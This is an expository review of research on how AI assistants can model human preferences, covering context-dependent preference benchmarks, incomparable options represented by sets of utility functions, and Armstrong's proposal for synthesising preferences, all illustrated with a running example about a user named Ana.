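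To test the scoring step, Pitis and colleagues built pairs of contexts that reverse which response is better. In one example, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition and history suits a student in a nutrition class, while one about sales suits a student entering a business competition. Without the context, models did no better than chance. GPT-4 Turbo picked the right response 90% of the time when given a short statement of what mattered, but only 75% of the time when it had to infer this from a description of the situation. A much smaller model trained on such pairs reached 98.5% and 96%, respectively. The researchers generated the pairs with GPT-4 Turbo and designed them to be easy to judge once the context was known.

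Some models barely reacted to the context. When instructed to rate bad answers highly, one small Llama 3 model still favoured the ordinarily better answer 87% of the time on one dataset. Such a model could recommend Ana's weekday café even when told that it is Saturday.

Pitis and colleagues also tried to infer a user profile, which serves as lasting context, from a few choices. Their trained model matched the choices of five simulated users 53% of the time without a profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the true profile. But because the same profile applies to every request, it helps with Ana's weekends only if it records how her preferences change.

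Gârbacea surveys later designs. Some split the reward into a part that all users share and a personal part. Others send each request to one of several specialised modules, depending on the user and the context. The simplest design puts past conversations or stated preferences into the prompt. This needs no retraining, but long histories may have to be shortened, losing information, and the language model must identify which parts of the history apply to the new request.

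### Finding the relevant part of a history

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer preferences that depend on context. Its benchmark contains 756 simulated histories, each with eight past conversations and a new request. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, but welcomes computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The user never states the preference outright, but complains about drafts until the assistant gets it right. The new request names the relevant collaborator, and the model has to infer what the user wants.

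None of the ten models did well. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered about 65% of what the user wanted, and only 49% of what it inferred was correct. Most of the difficulty was in finding the right conversations. When Kim and colleagues supplied only the conversations that shared the relevant preference, those figures rose to 85% and 70%. When they stated the preference outright, the model's responses scored 9.6 out of 10 for satisfying it, compared with 7.2 when it worked from the full history.

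Kim and colleagues read 50 of the worst inferences from each of two models. With DeepSeek-R1, 86% of the errors came from using a preference from the wrong context, such as applying Dr. Chen's rule to Dr. Park's paper. Llama 3.1 405B more often ignored the history and inferred the preference from the request alone. Most models did best when the user had changed their mind over time, apparently because they relied on the latest conversations, which were usually the relevant ones in those cases. The same approach would fail with Ana every Saturday, because the previous five days don't show what she wants that day.

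The models are now old, and one of the ten, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated most of the data. The histories are also tidier than real ones, because each conversation depends on a single factor that the user names at the start. Ana, by contrast, doesn't begin her requests by saying whether she has work.

### Deciding when a known preference applies

An assistant can know a user's preference and still apply it where it doesn't belong. The benchmark *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) tests for this by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation. In one pair, a user who loves very hot food asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is choosing dinner for one. In the second, the user is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The preference should guide the answer only in the first situation.

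The benchmark has 1,227 such pairs, based on 45 preferences about things like food, films and daily routines. The situations differ in circumstances such as who is present, who will receive the item, how much time or money is available, and how the user feels. Each model receives a list of 16 memories that includes the preference, with an instruction to use memories when relevant. The two situations appear in separate conversations.

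Lu and colleagues gave eight models two versions of the task. In the multiple-choice version, the model chose from the same four replies in both situations. One reply followed the preference, two set it aside, and one was off topic. To succeed on a pair, the model had to follow the preference in the first situation and choose either reply that set it aside in the second. Random choices would succeed on 12.5% of pairs. In the other version, the model wrote its own answers. It succeeded if it used the preference only where it applied and both answers suited their situations.

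| Model | Chose suitably in both situations | Wrote suitable answers to both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
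| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The first two columns use different scoring rules, so the size of the gap between them means little. A better comparison uses only the pairs on which a model chose suitably in both situations. Even on those pairs, models used the preference in both of their written answers 72% to 92% of the time. Seeing a reply that sets the preference aside may help a model recognise that it can do so.

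The memories seem to cause most of the overuse of the preference. When the preference shouldn't apply, six models' written answers scored 65 to 84 out of 100 for relying on it. When Lu and colleagues removed the memories, the scores fell to 8 to 16. Shortening the list to five memories made little difference to which replies the models chose.

A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without being applicable, had mixed results. GPT-6 Astra's success with written answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, but Kimi K3's fell from 10.6% to 9.5%. When choosing among replies, most models used the preference less often, both where it applied and where it didn't. A separate classifier, used only to decide whether the preference applied, marked it as applicable in 88% of the situations where it was and 25% of those where it wasn't. This suggests deciding whether a preference applies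 before writing the answer, although Lu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this would improve the answers.

Some of the failures are open to dispute. One user drinks only hand-poured coffee and has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn, buying some food and walking to another coffee shop later. This counted as a failure because the answer didn't work within the user's credit. But someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well prefer no coffee to coffee from an urn. The scoring is also strict about compromise. In the second situation, any reliance on the preference counts as a failure, so a model could fail for suggesting a mild soup with chilli oil on the side for the user, even if both diners would be happy.

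GPT-5.5 wrote the benchmark's requests, situations and replies, and DeepSeek V4 Flash checked them and later judged the tested models' written answers. The researchers revised 107 of a set of 200 pairs before two people reviewed the whole set. Both reviewers agreed with the original labels for all 93 unrevised pairs and for 87 of the revised ones. However, the models were tested on the original versions of the pairs, and nobody compared DeepSeek's verdicts on the written answers with human verdicts.

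Lu and colleagues also left out pairs in which a model's written answer covered both cases, such as one dish if the user is alone and another if they have company. These pairs and those with invalid outputs made up between 6% and 18% of each model's total. Excluding them doesn't explain the low scores, since no model would exceed about 29% even if every excluded pair counted as a success. In these tests, the user has already described the situation, so an answer that covers both cases doesn't use that information. But if Ana's assistant doesn't know whether she will be eating alone, such an answer may be the best it can give.

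## Representing options a person cannot rank

Ana's assistant can tell whether she wants a quiet café if it knows what day it is, but no such fact would let it rank her two job offers. Suppose she cares only about pay and meaning in a job, and scores each out of 10. She gives Job A, work abroad that she would love, 6 for pay and 9 for meaning. She gives Job B, a secure post near her parents, 9 for pay and 5 for meaning. She has read both contracts and prefers neither job. A single score for each job cannot express this, so her assistant needs another way to represent her view.

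### The small-improvement test

Ana's offers are incomparable rather than equally good because a slightly higher salary at one would not make her prefer it to the other. Philosophers call this check the *small-improvement test*. Suppose the employer abroad improves job A to A+, which scores 6.5 for pay and still 9 for meaning. Ana prefers A+ to A, but she still has no preference between A+ and B. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so she would have to prefer A+ to B.

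*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) illustrates the test with desserts. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but the person still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. Leonard Savage used similar comparisons in 1954 to tell preference from indifference, and Ronald de Sousa used them in 1974 to argue that people cannot compare some options. Many philosophers call such options "incommensurable", but Chang uses that word to mean only that no common unit measures them. People can still rank some options that have no common unit, such as a lifetime achievement and a slice of pie, since the achievement adds more to a life.

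A person who can't notice small differences can give the same three answers. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe a person with one utility function who can tell two options apart only if their values differ by more than some threshold. Suppose Ana's threshold is 1 point, and A is worth 10 to her, B 10.6 and A+ 11.2. She would notice that A+ is better than A, but she couldn't tell B apart from either of them. She would seem to find A and B incomparable, even though B is slightly better for her.

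A further raise can test this explanation. Suppose the employer abroad increases the pay score again, to 6.8, and Ana notices that improvement too. If she had one utility function and a threshold of 1, the latest offer would be worth over 2 points more than A. B couldn't be within 1 point of both, so she would rank it against at least one of them. If she still can't rank B against either, a single function with a fixed threshold doesn't explain her answers.

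Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed a different test, mentioned in Cailloux and Destercke's *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2017). It counts two options as incomparable if the person would pay a small price to postpone the decision. But some people may only want time to learn more, as with the shoppers who put off buying a CD player.

### Several utility functions instead of one

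In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann studied utility theory without the completeness axiom. He showed that a single function can still match every preference a person has, but it also adds rankings the person doesn't have. For example, averaging pay and meaning gives A+ a score of 7.75, A 7.5 and B 7. These scores match Ana's preference for A+ over A, but they also rank A above B, which she does not.

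In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences without adding any rankings. Their theorem covers choices with uncertain outcomes and keeps the other main axioms of expected utility. On their account, a person regards x as at least as good as y exactly when

expected u(x) ≥ expected u(y) for every utility function u in the set

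Ana's set could consist of one function for pay and one for meaning. A+ is as good as A on meaning and better on pay, so she prefers it. B is better than A on pay and worse on meaning, so she ranks neither above the other, and the same goes for B and A+. Whether she ought to rank such pairs is a separate question, which depends partly on *money pumps*, series of trades that leave a person worse off.

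The same formula can describe a learner that lacks information about someone with complete preferences. Cailloux and Destercke review methods in which an analyst keeps every model that fits the person's answers so far and ranks one option above another only if all those models agree. Further answers rule out some of the models, which can let the analyst rank options that were previously unranked.

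Other methods treat gaps as part of the preferences themselves. In one of Cailloux and Destercke's examples, an option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria and isn't worse by 2 or more on any of them. An option scoring (1, 1, 0) does better than one scoring (0, 0, 2) on two criteria, but it falls short by 2 on the third, so it fails the test. The second option also fails, because it does better on only one criterion. Neither option ranks above the other, even though the analyst knows the whole rule and all the scores. Ana's gap is of this kind because she cares about both pay and meaning, and learning more about her won't change that.

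### Choosing from three or more

If A and B are the only jobs on offer, the assistant can keep both. Suppose Ana also gets an offer for job C, which scores 7 for pay and 6.5 for meaning. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon discuss two rules that treat C differently.

- The *Pareto rule* keeps every option that no other option beats. To beat an option, another must be at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. C survives, because A pays less and B would mean less to her.
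- The *best-on-one rule* keeps only options that come top on at least one function. B has the best pay and A has the most meaning, so C is out.

The rules agree on a choice between two options as long as there are no ties. A and A+ tie on meaning, so a literal best-on-one rule would keep both, even though A+ is the same job with more money.

The Pareto rule allows compromises, including poor ones. No fixed weighting of pay and meaning puts C first. C comes closest when pay gets 57% of the weight, but it still scores 6.8 while A and B score 7.3. A job scoring 7.5 on both pay and meaning would be more attractive. With 55% of the weight on pay, it would beat both A (7.35) and B (7.2), but the best-on-one rule would still discard it because it comes top on neither.

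The assistant could keep that job on the shortlist by adding the 55% blend to Ana's set of functions. Any two options would still rank the same way under the formula above, because an option that is at least as good on both pay and meaning is also at least as good on any blend of them. Two sets of functions that describe the same preferences between pairs can therefore produce different shortlists under the best-on-one rule.

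### Learning from answers that keep several options

An assistant that doesn't know Ana's utility functions can try to infer them from her choices. It learns more about which options she can't rank if she can make a *set-valued choice*, in which she may keep several options. For example, if the assistant shows her A, B and a dull, badly paid job, she might keep A and B and reject the third.

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, built a learner for such answers. It assumes that the person has several hidden utility functions and follows the Pareto rule, with occasional mistakes. For each function, it starts from a *Gaussian process*, a prior over functions that usually treats similar options as having similar values. It then looks for functions that explain the answers, which means that no kept option should beat another kept option,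 and each rejected option should be beaten by at least one kept option. The person doesn't have to say which option beat a rejected one, which makes the questions easier to answer but leaves more to infer when the menus are long.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon give an example in which each option is a number and a simulated person has two hidden functions.

| Option | Value on one function | Value on the other |
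|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

When offered 2.8 and 6.8, the person keeps only 6.8, which is better on both functions. When offered 5.2 and 6.8, they keep both, because each is better on one function. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the learner recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that preserve the order of the options. Its posterior was over pairs of functions, and such a posterior can narrow with more data even though the two functions rank 5.2 and 6.8 in opposite orders. An assistant that learns this way could become almost certain that Ana has no ranking of her job offers, which a posterior over single utility functions can't express.

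The learner can also estimate how many utility functions a person has. Benavoli and colleagues fit models with one function, two functions and so on, and compare how well each predicts choices left out of the fitting. They tested this on choices simulated from five datasets of measurements, treating the measured properties as hidden utilities. In one dataset, these properties were the roughness, strength and elongation of manufactured parts. The method correctly found three functions in every dataset.

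Versions with only one utility function did far worse in these tests, but the model's assumptions put them at a disadvantage. The model rules out ties between different options, so a person with a single function is expected to choose just one option from every menu. A single-function version therefore fits poorly when someone keeps two. If Ana kept two cafés because she liked them equally, the method would tend to infer that she has more than one utility function. The comparison did not include a single function with ties or with a threshold for noticing differences.

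Allowing set-valued answers also improved predictions. On the manufacturing data, the set-valued learner was right 90% of the time. An ordinary preference learner needs a winner for every pair, so the researchers had to supply one wherever the properties conflicted. The ordinary learner was right 74% of the time when they flipped a coin and 84% when they chose the option favored by most of the three properties. On one of the other datasets, the majority method did slightly better than the set-valued learner, 93% to 91%.

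### Why forced choices look erratic

Most preference data come from questions that don't let people keep both options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon work out how a person with two utility functions would appear to a system learning from such questions. They assume the person makes each choice by weighing the two functions against each other, with weights that vary a little from one occasion to the next.

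Suppose Ana's weight on pay, *w*, averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Her score for job A is 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*), and her score for B is 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*). The difference is

A − B = 4 − 7*w*

On average A leads by 0.5, and the lead has a standard deviation of 7 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the weights roughly follow a bell curve, she picks A with probability Φ(0.5/0.7), or about 76%. The rest of the time she contradicts her usual choice. For the two versions of the job abroad, the difference is

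A+ − A = 0.5*w*

which is positive whatever the weight, as long as she cares about pay at all. She therefore almost never picks A over A+, although A+ is only slightly better.

A learner that assumes every comparison is equally noisy would misinterpret this. Suppose it has the average values of the three jobs and sets its noise level to match her choices between A and B.

| Choice | How often Ana makes it | What constant noise predicts |
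|---|---|---|
| A over B | 76% | 76% |
| A+ over A | Almost always | 64% |
| A+ over B | 88% | 86% |

The learner expects her to choose the lower salary for the same job more than a third of the time. The Bradley–Terry model has the same weakness, because it also treats a small difference in value as a likely source of mistakes. In the formula of Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, the spread depends on the pair:

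spread = (standard deviation of the weight) × |gap in pay − gap in meaning|

The spread is large when the gaps point in opposite directions, as with A and B. A learner that assumes constant noise would treat Ana's choices as careless, but she has consistently followed a rule of never choosing a job that another one beats. The paper also uses this result to analyse when a machine should defer to a person, and it concludes that people should be able to say that two options are incomparable.

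Someone can give erratic answers without finding the options incomparable. A person whose complete ranking changes with their mood could give the same answers, because in this model each forced choice follows one definite set of weights. Comparing consistency across pairs is more informative than looking at inconsistency on any one pair. If Ana wavers between A and B but always makes the same choice between A and A+, random errors of a fixed size don't explain her answers well.

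### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify incomparable options. Many such agents combine their objectives into a single score, so they can only rank two options or treat them as equal. Others apply the Pareto rule, which keeps an option unless another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Wang objects that this rule can keep two options either because they are equally good or because they are incomparable, and the agent can't tell which. For example, one shopper may regard three apples and four oranges as exactly as good as one apple and seven oranges, while another finds the two bundles incomparable. The Pareto rule keeps both bundles for both shoppers.

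The rule also keeps options that nobody would seriously consider. Suppose job D scores 9.5 for pay but only 1 for meaning, and Ana would reject it at once in favour of A. The rule still keeps D because it pays more than any of the other jobs. Wang points out that measuring how evenly an agent's probabilities are spread over the options doesn't help either, because the spread can also be even when the agent is uncertain or the options are equally good.

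Wang sees several dangers in agents that can't represent hard choices. Designers often can't name one correct set of weights for values such as fairness and efficiency, so an agent that requires exact weights can't represent their view. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. And if a traveller picks Lisbon over Barcelona, the record doesn't show whether they preferred Lisbon, chose arbitrarily or came to prefer it after deliberating.

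Wang's tentative solution is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. The agent has a preference only if all the models agree, and the choice is hard if they disagree. The idea draws on work by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. For Ana, a minimal ensemble could have two models, one that puts 35% of the weight on pay and one that puts 65%.

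| Job | Pay | Meaning | Score with 35% on pay | Score with 65% on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 7.95 | 7.05 |
| A+ | 6.5 | 9 | 8.13 | 7.38 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 6.40 | 7.60 |
| C | 7 | 6.5 | 6.68 | 6.83 |
| D | 9.5 | 1 | 3.98 | 6.53 |

The two models rank A and B in opposite orders, even after the small raise, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. Both score A+ above A and A above D, which rules out D, the job Ana would never consider. Both also score A above C, so C no longer survives the Pareto rule if these two scores replace pay and meaning as the utility functions. A larger raise would settle the choice between A and B, because both models would score the job abroad above B once its pay score passed about 6.85.

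Mathematically, this is a set of utility functions of the kind that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok described. It has trouble with real ties. Two jobs can score the same on both weightings only if they offer the same pay and the same meaning. If a little more pay exactly made up for a little less meaning in Ana's view, at least one of the models would still score one job higher than the other. The ensemble could then classify the choice as hard when she was merely indifferent. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual sketch and leaves open whether engineers could build it at reasonable cost. The system would also need a way to set the range of weights.

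Set-valued choices could supply that range. If Ana keeps A and rejects D, a learner that assumes the Pareto rule can't use pay and meaning as her hidden functions, because D's pay would keep it among her chosen options. It has to find functions that rank A above D, as both weightings in the table do. The learner can then apply the small-improvement test to its own predictions. For the job offers, it should predict that Ana would keep both B and A+. For two cafés she likes equally, it should predict that she would choose the one offering a free coffee, provided it has seen how she responds to such improvements.

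*Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation* (2021) puts such a learner inside an optimiser, whose predictions were better after learning from 300 menus than from 100. An optimiser can therefore work with unranked options, so Wang's argument is strongest against agents that optimise fixed objectives. Wang accepts that a system could in principle learn people's responses to hard choices from enough good data, but doubts that people could reliably label options as incomparable rather than equal. A set-valued choice is easier for Ana, because she only has to say which jobs she would still consider.

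When a person keeps two options, her answer doesn't show why. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that economists traditionally treat two options in the same set as equally good, whereas their own model treats them as incomparable. They also use hidden functions to represent a lack of knowledge. A laptop buyer may keep a fast machine and a light one because she doesn't yet know whether she will be running simulations, and her indecision may disappear if she finds out. Offering her an improved version of one option can help distinguish incomparability from equality, but not from this kind of ignorance.

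Wang argues that an agent may recognise a hard choice and still be unable to resolve it as a person could. A person can sometimes reconsider what they want until they prefer one option, but current systems can revise their objectives only within a framework that people have designed. This limitation matters less for Ana's assistant than for an agent that makes its own decisions, because Ana is the one who would have to form the preference.

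### Parity, vagueness or ignorance

Philosophers disagree about why a small improvement to one option can fail to settle a choice. They mostly ask which option is better, rather than which one a person prefers, but the correct explanation affects what Ana's assistant should expect to find if it keeps investigating.

| Account | What it implies about jobs A and B | Whether more information could reveal a ranking |
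|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better for Ana or they are equally good, but she can't tell which | Yes, if the facts are within reach |
| Incomparability | No relation of better, worse or equal holds, nor any other comparison | No |
| Parity | They are comparable, but in a fourth way | No |
| Vagueness | It is unsettled whether A is better | No, unless she makes her standards more exact |

*Epistemicism* is the view that hard choices are hard only because people are ignorant. Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons. Which dessert tastes better to someone right now depends on their own judgement, so if they have tasted both, they aren't missing any information. Chang adds that decisions don't require complete knowledge. People can be certain enough that they turned off the kitchen lights to continue on their way to work, and they can similarly be certain enough that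 neither of two options is better.

This reply is more convincing for desserts than for jobs. Ana can't yet know whether she would be lonely abroad, and the answer could well matter to her. Wang argues that full information would still leave some choices hard, using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Even if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, he would still have to decide how to weigh them. Wang notes that epistemicism is a minority view, but it may explain part of Ana's difficulty.

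Chang thinks such options are *on a par*, meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Andersson and Herlitz summarise her main argument, the chaining argument, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022). In Ana's case, if the meaning of job A were lowered to 4, A would be worse than B on both counts, so the two would clearly be comparable. A's meaning could then be raised back to its original level in tiny steps. If a tiny change in one respect can never make comparable options incomparable, the original job A must also be comparable with B.

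Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The two-function model of Ana's preferences also conflicts with Chang's premise. In that model, B ranks above the job abroad until the meaning score of the job abroad passes 5, when a tiny improvement leaves the two unranked. A defender of parity could answer that the sharp boundary is an artefact of the model.

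Broome thinks the phenomenon is vagueness. In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, he compares "better" with "redder". A reddish orange is definitely redder than some purples and definitely less red than pure red, but for some shades in between there is no definite answer. One analysis counts a statement as definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words exact. For Ana, each acceptable way of making "better" exact might be a specific weight on pay. A is better than B on weights below 57% and worse on weights above that. If some weights on each side are acceptable, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that A is better, whereas on Chang's view it is definitely false.

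Part of Broome's case is that vagueness comes in degrees. As the pay for the job abroad rises, that job is better than B under more of the acceptable weights, and eventually under all of them. This fits the sense that Ana gets closer to a preference before she has one. Broome finds this sense harder to explain if, throughout some range of pay, it is definitely false that either job is better, though he calls the evidence inconclusive.

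Broome once relied on a stronger argument, which used the principle that if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who, when choosing a holiday destination, prefers any large country to any country that isn't large and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which could be true only if France were definitely large.

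Chang objects that if it were merely unsettled which option to choose, it would always be rational to choose arbitrarily, and that this misses what makes such choices hard. Choosing arbitrarily does seem wrong for Sartre's student, but it seems fine for Wang's choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, which can also pass the small-improvement test. The difference may be how much is at stake rather than how the options compare.

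A set of utility functions can serve an assistant under most of these accounts. If Broome is right, each function is one acceptable way of making "better for Ana" exact. Andersson and Herlitz describe Rabinowicz's proposal that two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. On that view, each function could represent a permissible ranking. In both cases the assistant would leave A and B unranked and have no reason to expect further questions to reveal that one is better. If Ana is only ignorant, a posterior over single utility functions is the better model, and a week at the office abroad might tell her which job she prefers. Her present choices don't show which account is true, because she would keep both offers in each case.

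## Whether conflicting preferences should be combined into one utility function

Ana's assistant could now hold a set of utility functions for her. Some apply on particular days, and others differ in how they weigh pay against meaning. The assistant could act on the set directly or first merge it into one function that ranks everything. Armstrong has a detailed plan for merging. Critics doubt that merging is necessary, and some doubt that the result would still describe Ana.

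### Why combine at all

A person with conflicting wishes can still have a complete ranking of their options. Wang points out that incommensurability holds between options, not objectives. Someone who wants both comfort and low fares can rank every train ticket if they know how much extra they would pay for a better seat. Ana often makes such trade-offs, and an assistant that never combined her wishes couldn't choose a ticket for her.

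Nobody has an opinion about every pair of options, but a person can have a complete ranking without one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) compares a person's preferences to a calculator, which uses a short procedure to work out each sum when someone needs it instead of storing every sum. Ana's utility function could be a similar procedure for comparing options.

Armstrong's main reason for combining preferences into one utility function is stability. An advanced AI system may be able to rewrite itself, and Armstrong expects a utility function to survive this better than other kinds of preferences. Designers should therefore make the system's preferences stable from the start, because unstable ones might change at random until they settled. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between systems or situations. These arguments matter most for very powerful systems, and they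 give little reason to merge a person's preferences when the system is only helping them book cafés.

### Armstrong's synthesis, step by step

In 2019 Armstrong set out a research agenda for turning one person's preferences at one time into one utility function. It starts from *partial preferences*, limited comparisons a person makes within one of their own mental models. Each comparison changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, as in "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Armstrong looks inside the person's thinking because behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they choose. Armstrong acknowledges that counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption.

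Finding the comparisons is the hardest part. A system would have to work out which part of Ana's thinking stands for "quiet". Armstrong's suggested test is whether a variable in her head reliably predicts how quiet places really are. Without a way to read such variables from her brain, the system would have to rely on substitutes, such as what Ana says when she has no reason to mislead anyone. She also has only a few comparisons in mind at any moment, so the method includes those she would make if asked hypothetical questions too short to talk her into anything.

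Suppose a colleague invites Ana for drinks on Thursday. The assistant finds that she prefers company to being alone, a quiet evening to a loud one, and pleasing a colleague to disappointing one. It also finds that she doesn't want to go to things only because she can't say no. Armstrong next sorts these preferences. The last is a *meta-preference*, because it concerns her own preferences, and the others are about the world. Armstrong keeps a separate category for wishes about one's identity, such as wanting to be a loyal friend, because they seem more fragile than other wishes.

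The system then extends each comparison beyond the case that prompted it. Someone who avoids an alley because they fear being mugged probably objects to violence and theft elsewhere too. Some concepts don't extend well. A preference for "natural" products may make little sense in a world of new technologies, but the person may associate "natural" with "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", which are easier to apply there. Armstrong gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where people's concepts are least reliable.

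The system puts the preferences on a common scale, weights them by strength and adds them up. In this invented example, it scores Ana's three possible evenings on each preference, from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best.

| Partial preference | Weight | Stay late | Stay an hour | Go straight home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company over being alone | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| A quiet evening over a loud one | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
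| Pleasing a colleague over disappointing one | 4 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 60 | 69 | 50 |

The assistant would suggest staying an hour. Armstrong expects a weighted sum to produce compromises like this naturally, but it does so only when they are good enough. This one is, because an hour at the bar earns Ana most of her colleague's goodwill. If staying an hour scored 5 on every row, its total would be 55, halfway between the other two, and no choice of weights could put it ahead of both.

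Finally, meta-preferences adjust the weights. Ana doesn't want to go out when her only reason is that she can't say no, so the assistant reduces the weight on pleasing her colleague. If it halves the weight from 4 to 2, staying an hour still wins, 53 to 50. If it cuts the weight to 1, going home wins, 50 to 45. The assistant can infer from Ana's meta-preference that the weight should be lower, but to decide how much lower, it would also need to know how strongly she holds that meta-preference.

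The common scale matters just as much. Suppose the designers measure quiet against every evening Ana can imagine, including one next to a building site. Staying late at the loud bar now scores 5 for quiet, staying an hour 7.5 and going home 10. With the weight on pleasing her colleague still at 1, staying an hour gets a total of 57.5, staying late 55 and going home 50. Going home drops from first place to last, although Ana herself hasn't changed. Armstrong suggests taking the scale from her own trade-offs, such as how much quiet she would give up to avoid disappointing someone. This works if she has such an exchange rate, but she has no exact one for her job offers.

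Armstrong accepts that designers could synthesize a person's preferences in many ways. The resulting function needs to be adequate, not uniquely correct or elegant. Armstrong hopes that all reasonable versions would avoid disasters, such as an AI system ending all meaningful human contact because contact sometimes causes pain. Most people have strong preferences against total loneliness, so any synthesis that included those preferences should reject that plan.

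This is a sensible standard for avoiding catastrophes, and it's easy to meet on a Thursday evening, when all three options are tolerable. It is much less reassuring for the job offers, because both jobs are adequate and the standard would let a designer's choice of scale determine which country Ana lives in.

Charlie Steiner (2019), in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, prefers Armstrong's outline to most proposals but thinks it relies on too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features that people could understand, then got better results from larger models with more computing power. Steiner also distrusts the use of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. After a muddled week, for example, Ana might say she wants to be consistent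 above all. An assistant that gave this wish enough weight would stop treating her weekends differently from her workdays.

Armstrong's scheme offers some protection, because a meta-preference doesn't automatically override other preferences. For example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person. But the protection depends on getting the weights right.

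### What Ana would want if she knew more

Armstrong's function corrects factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person because they think the relationship will make them happy and respected, the synthesis records the wish for happiness and respect, so the system steers them away from the relationship if it would bring neither. Similarly, if Ana's colleague doesn't care whether she comes for drinks, her wish not to disappoint anyone gives her no reason to go. The synthesis doesn't correct people's values, however, so a selfish person would get a selfish function.

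Other proposals would use *idealised preferences*, the ones a person would have with better information and more time to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe three versions. In the simplest, a person has settled tastes but is still discovering them, as with Ana and oysters. In another, the system replaces the person's false beliefs with true ones and works out what they would then want. In the most ambitious, the system models the person's reasoning to predict what they would want after more thought.

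These proposals work well when Ana lacks an ordinary fact. If she picks a restaurant without knowing it has closed, an assistant serves her better by acting on what she would choose if she knew. Idealisation also gives the assistant a reason to trust her careful decisions more than her hasty ones.

The idea is harder to apply when the information would change Ana herself. If she tasted the world's best wines, she might stop liking the cheap one she enjoys now, but that wouldn't be a reason to stop buying it for her. The philosopher Peter Railton's version avoids this problem by asking what a fully informed Ana would want for Ana as she is. The informed Ana could approve of the cheap wine without wanting any herself.

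Railton's version still assumes that more information and thought would lead to one answer, but Ana's view might depend on which of two persuasive arguments she heard first. Armstrong similarly objects to relying on someone who reflects for a very long time, because their values might drift at random before they settle.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the further problem that people's values can change without their becoming better informed. People may take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life. Suppose that five years abroad would make Ana care more about adventure, and five years near her parents would make her care more about family. Each future Ana could know all the facts and be glad of her choice. Asking what Ana would want on reflection then gives two answers, and neither future Ana is more rational than the other.

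People can also adapt to bad circumstances. Someone in an oppressive or addictive environment may come to want only what it offers, so an assistant shouldn't automatically serve their latest preferences. It could instead combine the preferences of the person's past, present and future selves, but it would have to decide how much each self counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that this approach treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores the unity of a life.

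Some economists try to recover a person's true preferences by removing the effects of poor attention, limited information and weak self-control from their choices, a procedure known as *preference purification*. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose wishes are distorted by psychological flaws. They argued that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

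They object that a person's preferences could still depend on context even after every mistake in reasoning was removed. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the customer might still feel a stronger desire for whatever is at the front, and feeling it involves no mistake in reasoning.

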